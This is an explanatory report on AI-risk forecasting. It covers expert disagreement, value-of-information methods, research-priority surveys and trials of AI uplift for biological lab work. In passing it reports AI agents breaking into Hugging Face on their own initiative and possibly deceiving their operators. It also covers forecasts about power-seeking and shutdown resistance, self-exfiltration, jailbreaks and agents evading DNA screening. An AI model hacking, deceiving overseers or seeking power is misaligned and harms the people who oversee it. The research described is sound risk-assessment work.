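| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 0.10% / 0.10% | 2% / 24% |

The concerned participants already expected that a sufficiently capable AI system could kill everyone, so they would learn little from news about lethal technology. They were much less sure whether anyone would solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, in time. The sceptics doubted that AI could kill everyone or would try to, so they cared more about progress in lethal technologies and about demonstrations of power-seeking, such as an AI system swinging an election on its own initiative.

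Funders therefore can't assume that an important result will narrow the disagreement. A breakthrough in alignment theory might greatly reassure the concerned group without moving the sceptics, which would narrow the gap. But if the researchers in the third row don't change their minds, the concerned participants will become more worried and the sceptics won't respond, so the gap will grow. Because that outcome was likelier, FRI expected this question to widen the disagreement by about 10% for the middle pair.

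Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because participants would take such a change as a sign of convincing new evidence. If so, a study may persuade more people when researchers from both sides help design it.

### The next thousand years

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI able to outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields would exist by 2100, and the median member of the concerned group gave 88%. FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

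| Median probability of at least one bad outcome | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

(FRI took each median separately, so the columns don't add up.)

FRI presents this as evidence that the groups disagree largely about timing, but the comparison both adds milder harms and extends the period. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics'. The ratio falls to less than five when the wider set of outcomes is counted over the same period, and to 1.3 when the period is also extended to a thousand years. Most of the convergence in the ratio therefore comes from including milder harms. In percentage points, however, including them widens the gap from 20 to 27, and only the longer period narrows it, to 10.

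Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected robots to lag behind software, a long tail of tasks to keep requiring people, and societies to hold back some powerful systems. They gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

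Nobody can check a forecast for the year 3023, and many participants stressed that they had little confidence in such numbers. But the answers show that the sceptics did not dismiss the danger. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### Different ideas of good evidence

FRI's last explanation is that the groups disagree about how to predict unprecedented events. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that elaborate theories about the future usually fail. The concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and were more willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps.

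Each side also thought the other's forecast required a long chain of events. As an invented example, suppose six things must all go wrong for humanity to die out, each with a 60% chance. The risk is then 0.6⁶, or about 5%. If six things must instead all go right for humanity to survive, with the same chances, the risk is about 95%. Discussing the individual steps won't settle which chain to start with.

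FRI's participants started with very different prior beliefs and heard few new facts in eight weeks, so even perfectly rational people in their position might have stayed far apart. A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann states that rational people can't disagree once they have common knowledge of each other's probabilities and rationality, but it assumes that they have identical priors. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that this assumption is doubtful in practice.

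Forecasters may also keep disagreeing because they defend the view of their professional circle, or because they make bolder claims about dates too distant for anyone to check. In the 2022 tournament, the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the long term but not about the short term. This fits the second explanation, but they could also sincerely think the danger lies decades away.

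Later work suggests that some of these differences extend beyond FRI's 22 participants. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of debates about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the speakers' disagreements into those about definitions, facts, causes and moral premises. FRI gave its participants a common definition, and several sceptics shared the concerned group's view that even a small risk was unacceptable, so most of their dispute was about facts and causes. In 2026, LEAP's panellists disagreed about whether early disasters would prompt governments to act, as FRI's groups had.

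### How far the 2023 results still apply

FRI chose its 22 participants because they disagreed strongly and could argue well, so they can't represent AI experts in general. People with less settled views might have converged more. With so few participants, chance could also have changed the ranking of many cruxes.

The conditional forecasts were unstable. FRI asked the concerned group how likely existential catastrophe would be if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. Their median answer was 37% after ten minutes' thought, but 17% when FRI asked again and gave them about an hour. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. Participants may also have pictured different events. A worried person who read that an AI system had resisted shutdown might imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic might imagine a harmless technicality.

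People may not know what would change their minds, either. Concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would make little difference to their forecasts, but half of those who lowered their forecasts during the project gave the policy response as the reason.

The project also ended three years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The intrusion alone doesn't resolve the METR question, which requires evaluators to find all three abilities. It comes closer to another of the sceptics' top cruxes, whether developers would disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it sought power. Hacking on the system's own initiative was one of the behaviours that counted as seeking power, but stopping a group of agents may not count as disabling the system. In 2023 the median sceptic gave this event a 5% chance and said that if it happened, they would put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%.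 The concerned group's median was 30%. The sceptics may have underestimated how much a real incident would affect them, but on these forecasts, even an event that clearly met the criteria would leave the concerned group's estimate 150 times as high as theirs.

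## Which uncertainties are worth studying first?

The participants in FRI's 2023 collaboration did not expect any single event before 2030 to settle their dispute. But they would learn much more from the answers to some questions than others, and a funder who can pay for only a few studies needs a way to tell which. *Value of information* is how much someone who doesn't yet know an answer can expect it to improve a forecast or a decision. Forecasts and decisions need separate measures, because an answer can change a forecast a great deal without changing what anyone should do.

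### What an answer would teach a forecaster

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, use FRI's measure for forecasts. Suppose an answer would move someone's probability of a catastrophe from p to r. The gain from that move is

G = r ln(r / p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r) / (1 − p))

Statisticians call G the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened. If r is the right probability, a forecaster who says r will score G points more, on average, than one who still says p.

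Nobody knows beforehand which answer will come, so the value of a yes-or-no question is the average of the two gains, weighted by the chance of each answer:

VOI = q × G(yes) + (1 − q) × G(no)

where q is the chance of "yes". Take a forecaster who puts a risk at 5%, and a question with a 30% chance of "yes".

| Answer | Chance | Risk afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 12% | 0.0377 |
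| No | 70% | 2% | 0.0121 |

The expected gain is

0.30 × 0.0377 + 0.70 × 0.0121 ≈ 0.0198

That number is hard to interpret by itself, so McCaslin and colleagues divide it by the expected gain from a perfect answer, which would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen. For a 5% risk, a perfect answer is worth

−0.05 ln 0.05 − 0.95 ln 0.95 ≈ 0.1985

The question is therefore worth about 10% of the maximum.

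Questions about dramatic but unlikely events tend to score lower. If an event would raise the forecaster's estimate from 5% to 50% but has only a 1% chance of happening, the question scores about 4% of the maximum. In 99 cases out of 100, the forecaster will learn that the event didn't happen and will barely change the estimate.

A question can also teach two people a lot without bringing them closer together. FRI's companion measure, the *value of discrimination*, starts with the current disagreement between two forecasts, a and b:

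D = (a − b) × [ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(b / (1 − b))]

D adds up what each person would gain by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. The value of discrimination is the current D minus the D the pair can expect after learning the answer. FRI weights the two possible answers by pooling the pair's estimates of q, as it did in the 2023 collaboration.

Suppose a second forecaster puts the same risk at 1%, also gives "yes" a 30% chance, and would move to 2.4% after "yes" and 0.4% after "no". Both forecasters would learn something, but their estimates would move together, and their expected disagreement would rise by about 2%. Now suppose the second forecaster gives "yes" only a 10% chance and would move to 5.5% after "yes" and 0.5% after "no". The answer should then remove nearly 60% of the disagreement, because the two forecasters now disagree more about which answer will come and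 less about what it would imply for the risk.

### Interviewing experts for better questions

McCaslin and colleagues wanted to know whether experts could come up with more informative questions than the ones people were already forecasting. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed three superforecasters and 21 specialists, most of whom worked on AI safety or governance. Thirteen of the specialists put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 above 10%.

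Each interview took about an hour. The interviewer first asked for the person's probability of extinction, then asked which events would raise it the most if they happened. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening by a certain year, usually 2030. The interviewee chose the best candidate and gave a new probability of extinction, assuming it had happened. They then repeated this for two later dates. The result is a *conditional tree*, a diagram of possible events with a revised risk estimate after each one. FRI offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

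FRI's staff turned the experts' ideas into questions that could be resolved. One expert had imagined AI systems locking large numbers of people out of some important part of public life, with an inadequate response. The staff wrote a question that resolves "yes" if any of five things happens by 2030. One is AI systems keeping at least 1% of a country's people from their money for a year, and another is AI systems stopping at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from voting in a national election. The staff left out the condition that the response be inadequate, which would have been hard to judge.

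The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters, all sceptical about extinction from AI, rated them, spending about a minute on each. They then spent about 20 minutes on each of the questions FRI shortlisted. Eleven concerned experts rated random selections from the list. For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The table gives some examples.

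| Question | Superforecasters: share of maximum value | Concerned experts: share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the response does little to prevent a repeat | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of banking, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
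| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system by 2050 after it seeks power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2030, a panel of experts thinks extinction-level pathogens will be possible and affordable | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| By 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and, as far as experts can tell, aligned | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Platform question: OpenAI says by mid-2027 that it has solved the alignment of superintelligence | 0.28% | Not asked |
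| Platform question: AI passes a demanding Turing test before 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |

For questions due by 2030, the superforecasters found the interview questions nine times as informative, on average, as the platform questions (p = .025). If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance 2.5% of the time. The ratio was eleven for later questions, but the evidence was too weak to rule out chance (p = .10). Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten platform questions.

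The platform questions were easy to beat because the people who wrote them weren't trying to make them informative about extinction. Several were about things like robot football and AI-generated films. FRI had also picked 13 of its own 75 questions, mostly because they looked promising, so the result doesn't show that a typical interview question is nine times as good.

The exact ratio also depends heavily on one superforecaster's answer. The question about AI shutting people out of public life averaged 3.55% of the maximum score, largely because this forecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance and said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. That answer scored 25%. Without it, the question would average about 0.5%, and the advantage for 2030 would fall from nine times to roughly six. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a real minority of forecasters may hold such views, but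 eight people are too few to tell.

Ratings also changed between rounds. Every superforecaster who rated the revenue question in the one-minute round gave it no value, but in the longer round it came second among the questions due by 2030. For those questions, people's quick ratings barely correlated with their considered ones. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that interviews produce useful questions than it does for the rank of any particular question.

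The concerned experts' scores suggest that the debate will be hard to resolve soon. Their questions for 2030 averaged 0.6% of the maximum score, compared with 5.9% for those for 2050 to 2070. They expected to learn the most from finding out, decades from now, whether anyone had built an aligned system.

Several events together could matter much more than one. In early 2024, seven of the superforecasters considered every combination of the first, second, fourth and fifth events in the table. On average, they put the risk of extinction at 0.94%. If all four events happened, their estimate would be about 11 times as high, or roughly 10%. If none did, it would fall to about a third of its starting value. Even after all four events, their estimate would be lower than the concerned experts' existing estimate of 17%.

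The experts also said that AI shutting people out of public life would nearly double their estimate of extinction risk. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found this surprising, since such an event could frighten governments into acting and so reduce the risk. Both effects could be real, because the event would be a sign that the world was more dangerous than people had thought, even if the response made it safer. So for a funder, a high score identifies a good warning sign, which isn't necessarily something worth preventing or causing.

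### What has resolved since

Most of the 75 questions are due in 2030 or later, so there is little to score yet. The earliest is due in 2026 and requires at least two of three signs that AI is taking over research and software work. One sign is that three apps written entirely by AI are in commercial use.

Some of the later questions may already have answers. One is whether an AI system from a leading company will behave deceptively by 2030. A public report by the company that one of its most advanced models had done so would be enough for a "yes". The Hugging Face intrusion could also count if an inquiry concluded that the agents had deceived the people running them. The superforecasters put the chance of a "yes" at 32% and the experts at 66%. The superforecasters said that a "yes" would, on average, triple their estimates of extinction risk, while the experts would hardly change theirs.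 FRI could now ask both groups whether their estimates have changed.

It is less clear whether the intrusion settles the power-seeking question. In October 2024, well before the intrusion, the Metaculus forecast for *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* was 70%.

Few people have forecast these questions in public. McCaslin and colleagues feared this, suggesting that complicated questions might be less fun. In January 2025, Metaculus' question *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* had 16 forecasters and stood at 7.9%. Manifold's question of the same name was still open in December 2025 and stood at 34%, with even fewer participants.

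### What an answer is worth to a decision

A government usually wants evidence to help it make a decision. The value of information for that decision is the expected result of the best choice with the evidence, minus the expected result of the best choice without it.

Suppose a rule would cost $1 billion a year and halve the annual chance of an AI accident that does $100 billion of damage (the figures are invented). If the chance without the rule is p, the rule prevents an average of 0.5 × p × $100 billion of damage a year, so it pays for itself if p is above 2%. One camp of experts says p is 5% and another says 0.5%. The government considers the two camps equally likely to be right.

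| Net benefit per year | If the 5% camp is right | If the 0.5% camp is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule | +$1.5 billion | −$0.75 billion | +$375 million |
| Do not adopt it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose after learning who is right | +$1.5 billion | 0 | +$750 million |

Without more evidence, the government should adopt the rule. If it knew which camp was right, it would still adopt the rule in one case but save $750 million in the other. Settling the dispute is therefore worth $750 million − $375 million, or $375 million a year.

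Real studies are less conclusive. Imagine one that points to the right camp 80% of the time. If it points to the 5% camp, the government adopts the rule and can expect to gain

0.8 × $1.5 billion − 0.2 × $0.75 billion = $1.05 billion

If the study points to the other camp, the rule has an expected net benefit of

0.2 × $1.5 billion − 0.8 × $0.75 billion = −$0.3 billion

so the government does without it. The two results are equally likely, which gives an average of $525 million, or $150 million more than without the study. Reducing the study's accuracy from 100% to 80% has removed more than half of its value. A study that was right only 60% of the time would be worth nothing, because the rule would still look worthwhile after either result. In this example, a study has to be right more than two-thirds of the time before it can change the decision.

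The value of settling the dispute also depends on how close the decision is. If the government were 90% confident in the 5% camp, it would be worth only $75 million a year. If both camps put the chance above 2%, it would be worth nothing for this decision, because the government should adopt the rule whichever camp is right. That would be true even if the camps said 3% and 30%, which is still a tenfold disagreement. Yet on FRI's measure for forecasts, learning who was right would then score 17% of the maximum, compared with 9% for the dispute between 0.5% and 5%.

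The dispute might still matter to another decision. A stricter rule that cost $5 billion a year and did no more than halve the risk would be worth its cost only if the chance exceeded 10%, a threshold between the disputed estimates of 3% and 30%. Before dismissing a dispute as irrelevant, a government should therefore check whether it would affect the decision on any measure the government might realistically take.

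These calculations require a price for the harm and a weight for each camp's forecasts. The price is especially contentious for human extinction, and neither camp has a track record on catastrophes that could justify a particular weight. A government can partly address this by trying different values and checking whether the study remains worth its cost. The calculations also leave out any harm that happens while the government waits for the study.

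### A vote on research priorities

Funders more often ask experts directly what to study. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. Fifty-three responded between December 2024 and March 2025. About half worked in universities, and only one gave government as their main affiliation. Respondents rated only areas they knew about, so many areas received few ratings, and the team left out 29 areas that had too few.

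Participants rated how far they agreed with two statements about each area on a five-point scale. The *importance* statement was that solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing severe harm, defined as over 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The *tractability* statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a score out of 25. These were the top five areas.

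| Area | Importance | Tractability | Score | Ratings per scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
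| Testing for hacking capabilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |

The exact order is not reliable, because the top area would have dropped to third if one of the three people who rated its importance had given it a 4 instead of a 5. The general preference for measuring dangerous abilities is better supported. Finding abilities that a model hides or that nobody has yet measured came sixth and received the most ratings, 16 on each scale. Research on the mathematical theory of machine learning came near the bottom.

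Participants thought some areas were important but not tractable with $10 million. Several involve protecting the models themselves.

| Area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling access to models and hardening their interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Securing the supply chain and development process | 4.57 | 3.00 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself out of the developer's systems | 4.00 | 2.75 |
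| Protecting model weights and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 | 3.25 |

O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger programmes lasting two to five years for security work of this kind. A low tractability rating may only mean that $10 million is too little to make a difference, so the entries in the second table aren't necessarily poor investments.

All but one of the 53 participants rated at least one area 4 or higher on both scales. This could mean there is plenty of useful work to fund, as O'Brien and colleagues conclude. But participants were mostly rating their own specialities, and researchers may tend to think their own field is important and would benefit from more money. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody could check for this bias.

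### Votes and calculations

The survey covered far more topics than FRI's study. A participant can say in seconds whether an area seems important, while estimating the value of information requires a probability for each possible answer to a question and a revised forecast given that answer. Many of FRI's superforecasters at first gave contradictory answers. The survey also asked what additional money would achieve, which FRI's measure leaves out.

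But votes don't reliably show how much better one option is than another. Someone who expects a solution to cut the risk by 10% and someone who expects it to cut the risk by 80% can both "strongly agree" that the reduction would be significant. Multiplying two agreement scores doesn't produce a benefit per dollar, so an area that scores 20 isn't necessarily twice as good an investment as one that scores 10.

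Votes can also overstate a test's value, because the survey's importance question assumed that somebody would use the solutions. Tests for biological or hacking capabilities reduce harm only if a developer or government would act differently after a bad result. In the invented example, the study was worth $150 million a year because the government would drop the rule after one result and adopt it after the other.

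FRI's ranking has a different problem as a guide to funding. Its highest-scoring question would resolve "yes" only after AI had killed a million people, and no study can answer it early. The revenue question will resolve without any research. The question about pathogens is much more useful to a funder, because a government could convene a panel of virologists and synthetic biologists now. The superforecasters would learn something from the panel's answer but, judging by the ratings, the concerned experts would hardly change their views.

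A funder could use a vote to make a shortlist and then work out the value of information for each item on it. FRI tried something similar and found that quick screening can discard good questions. Five of its staff and collaborators guessed which questions the concerned experts would find informative. But a question picked at random from those that both they and the superforecasters had ranked in the bottom half came second among the experts' questions for 2030. Adding a few randomly chosen areas to the shortlist would be an easy way to check whether the vote had missed anything.

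For each shortlisted study, the funder could then ask the officials who would use it what they would do after each possible result. If they would do the same thing in every case, the money would be better spent elsewhere, unless the study might change some other decision.

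## What have studies settled about AI and biological weapons?

FRI has twice asked forecasters how particular findings about AI and biological weapons would change their risk estimates, and researchers have since obtained some of those findings. An AI model passed a test of virology knowledge years earlier than most experts expected. But when novices tried real laboratory work, AI helped them much less than most forecasters had predicted.

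### Forecasts that depended on a test

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then gave new estimates for 13 hypothetical AI capabilities, assuming that tests in early 2026 had found them. The generalists' answers were similar to those of the experts, whose medians appear below.

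| Assumption | Median expert's probability of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| A model matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. According to Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, virologists correctly answered 22.1% of the questions in their own specialities, while the leading model in the original study scored 43.8%. FRI had set a higher threshold, the score of the best of five teams of virologists. With SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, it found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that score by April 2025. Most of FRI's participants had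 not expected this until after 2030.

A forecaster who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% if a model passes can't have thought a pass very likely. If q is the chance of a pass and r is the risk without one,

0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r

Since r can't be negative, q is at most 20%. These are group medians, so the sum is only a rough check. Once a model had passed, consistent forecasters who learned nothing else would have changed their forecasts to 1.5%.

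When FRI put a very similar question to 77 forecasters later in 2025, however, their median was still 0.3%. They were a different group, and some may not have heard about o3's score. People may also be poor at predicting how they will react to evidence. The experts also gave a slightly higher risk for a good score on a written test than for AI enabling half of non-experts to make influenza virus, which is odd because the latter is much closer to the danger. The exact conditional figures are therefore less reliable than the general finding that experts thought such capabilities would raise the risk several times over.

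The experts forecast that the safeguards in the last row would remove almost 90% of the extra risk. AI companies would keep their models' weights private, so that outsiders could not copy and alter the models, and would guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. Large economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

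The experts were asked to assume that governments and companies had adopted these measures, but adopting them may be difficult. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of specialised biological AI tools in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. They also point out that screening often checks for similarity to known hazardous sequences and so may miss new designs. On one benchmark that includes evading such screening, every AI agent tested did better than the median human expert.

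### A trial with 153 novices

A high score on a written test doesn't show that a model can help someone do laboratory work, so researchers also run uplift studies, which compare people who have a model with people who don't. The group without the model can usually use the internet, so the difference between the groups measures marginal risk, the risk the model adds to what is already available online.

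Early uplift studies mostly asked people to write plans. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI study of 100 participants, in which GPT-4 improved performance slightly at most, and a RAND study, in which language models made no significant difference to the quality of attack plans. The few hands-on studies were short or had ten participants or fewer.

Active Site, a non-profit research group, ran a much larger study in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' biological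 safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory, and the virus was harmless.

Random assignment made it unlikely that one group was much more able than the other. The researchers registered their main measure of success in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from. Two funders, one of them an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, had seats on an advisory board but no authority over the study's design.

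The main measure was success at all three core tasks. The success rates for single tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
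| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with language models and five without them completed the core tasks. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, although the one for growing cells comes close. But the group with models got further on nearly all the smaller steps the researchers tracked.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that participants with language models were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that the language models helped at all was about 86%. They added this analysis after the trial, once they had seen how low the success rates were, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis.

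### What so few successes can show

Four people with language models succeeded, compared with five in the other group. With numbers this small, luck could easily determine which group did better. Two more successes would have put the group with language models ahead.

With five successes in the internet-only group, the language-model group would have needed at least 13 for the difference to be statistically significant by the researchers' test. That would be a success rate of 17%, about two and a half times the internet-only rate, so the study would probably have missed a real doubling of the success rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They had planned for a much larger effect, assuming that 18.8% would succeed without language models and 40.4% with them.

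On the core tasks, the 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with language models to the rate without them runs from 0.24 to 2.62. So the trial is compatible with language models making novices much less likely to succeed, having no effect, or more than doubling their success rate. At the upper limit, about 17% of people with language models would succeed, roughly 11 percentage points more than without them. For comparison, one scenario in the GovAI bioterrorism model has AI enabling an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a more difficult virus.

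The trial is therefore good evidence against very large uplift from the models of mid-2025, at least for novices working under these conditions, but those models may still have helped somewhat.

### Forecasts before and after the result

During the trial, Active Site asked FRI to collect forecasts of the outcome. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

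| Median forecast of success at all three core tasks | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Virologists knew the work best but had the largest errors, mainly because they overestimated how well novices would manage without AI. They may have been the least wrong about the effect of AI itself, which the trial was designed to measure. Their medians imply that language models would make success 1.3 times as likely, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant, so this trial can't show which kind of forecaster to trust.

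Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to estimate the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, deliberate or accidental, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had forecast the trial most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

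A small change seems reasonable because the outbreak question covers laboratory accidents and attacks by skilled people, and a trial with novices provides little evidence about either. The question also concerns 2028, when far better models than those in the trial will be available.

The forecasts also moved closer together. In the first survey, the middle half of forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, and Parry and colleagues report a notably narrower range in the second. They attribute this to the trial's result and to the forecasters having seen one another's answers. Since every forecaster saw both, nobody can tell how much of the agreement came from the evidence and how much from moving towards the group, which is a common problem with Delphi studies.

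In FRI's 2023 collaboration, sceptics and concerned participants still disagreed widely after eight weeks of discussion. The comparison with the biology survey is loose, because the survey didn't select people for their opposing views, but it suggests that a measurement can reduce disagreement in a way that discussion alone did not.

The forecasters also said how the results of a repeat trial with newer models would change their estimates of the outbreak risk. Their median estimate would be 0.7% if 25% of participants succeeded with language models and 5% without, and 1.3% if 50% succeeded with them.

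The 0.7% is puzzling because, before the trial's results came out, the median forecaster expected 27% of the people with language models to succeed and still put the outbreak risk at 0.3%. One possible explanation is that a jump from 5% to 25% within a year would alarm forecasters more than the level itself, because the jump would suggest that AI was improving quickly.

Few of the forecasters expected such a jump. Their median forecast for the group with language models was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030, and a quarter expected more than 15% in 2030. After the trial, forecasters may have become too confident that progress in the laboratory will be slow, just as most experts in the earlier study had expected slower progress on the virology test than actually occurred.

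### Unskilled hands or bad advice?

The usual explanation for the low success rates is *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing a task and can't easily get from written instructions. If it is the main obstacle, better chatbots will help novices only a little. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits this explanation. Those with language models also grew less convinced that the models were helping.

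Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), of SecureBio, challenge this view in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so governments shouldn't rely on inexperience for protection. The trial gives them some support, since more than half of the internet-only group grew human cells, which people had expected to be hard for beginners. But fewer than one in five people in either group produced the virus, even with all the materials supplied.

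Another group from SecureBio, working with RAND, used the trial's records to study where people had failed at assembling DNA. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that many had made mistakes before the work required any manual skill. Of the 77 people with language models, 60 got as far as requesting materials. The original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct, but many people had asked for more than they needed and then used the wrong items. Only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

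If all 60 had received good advice and then succeeded at the same rate as those who chose correctly, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Good advice also would not have changed the main result much, because only 18% of the group produced the virus, so at most 18% could have completed all three core tasks, however well they assembled DNA.

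Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly written questions better. This weakens the case for applying the 2025 result to current models. It doesn't show how much better novices would do now, because they would still have to recognise good advice and carry it out.

### Written tasks and trained people

On computer-based tasks, language models help novices far more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to them raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17% across eight sets of problems. That is about three and a half times the accuracy; the researchers describe it as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The one exception was long-form virology questions, where people with language models scored 0.53 and people without them 0.58, which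 is not a meaningful difference.

This is consistent with the laboratory trial, because people can need help with both knowledge and manual work, and a model may supply only knowledge. Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift figures from such different studies. They recommend measuring separately how much AI helps people find information, plan, troubleshoot, carry out the work and recover from failure, and reporting the results by level of expertise.

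AI developers also run uplift studies to decide whether a model is safe to release. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's study, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most participants had taken a relevant university-level course but had no degree in the subject. One group planned an attack using only the internet, one used Amazon's model from the start, and one wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

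Gupta and colleagues compared the groups to estimate separately how much the model helped people write a new plan and how much it helped them improve an existing one. They confirmed a material benefit only for radiological weapons, although in other areas too, specialists sometimes rated the model's instructions as highly as an expert's. The finding offers some reassurance about biology, but the study covered only written plans by people with limited training, using one model before its release. The company that built the model also helped run the study.

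The gap in the evidence about trained people is more serious. They can ask better questions and notice wrong answers, so they may gain more from a model than novices. In tests for Anthropic's 2026 assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning tasks with a model's help and 0.37 with only the internet, although none of their plans was judged fully workable. Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of whether AI helps experienced biologists do dangerous kinds of laboratory work.

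A trial of experts doing new work would be harder to run. In a METR post (2026) on the lessons of the Active Site trial, one of the trial's co-authors explains that experts are harder to recruit than novices and that success is harder to define when the work is new. The research is also riskier. But a government worried about a laboratory insider or a well-funded group with its own scientists can learn very little from how undergraduates perform.

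Automation could make the novice results less relevant too. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which an AI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA correctly. Someone using such equipment would need less manual skill than the participants in Active Site's trial, but would still have to obtain the equipment and materials without attracting attention.

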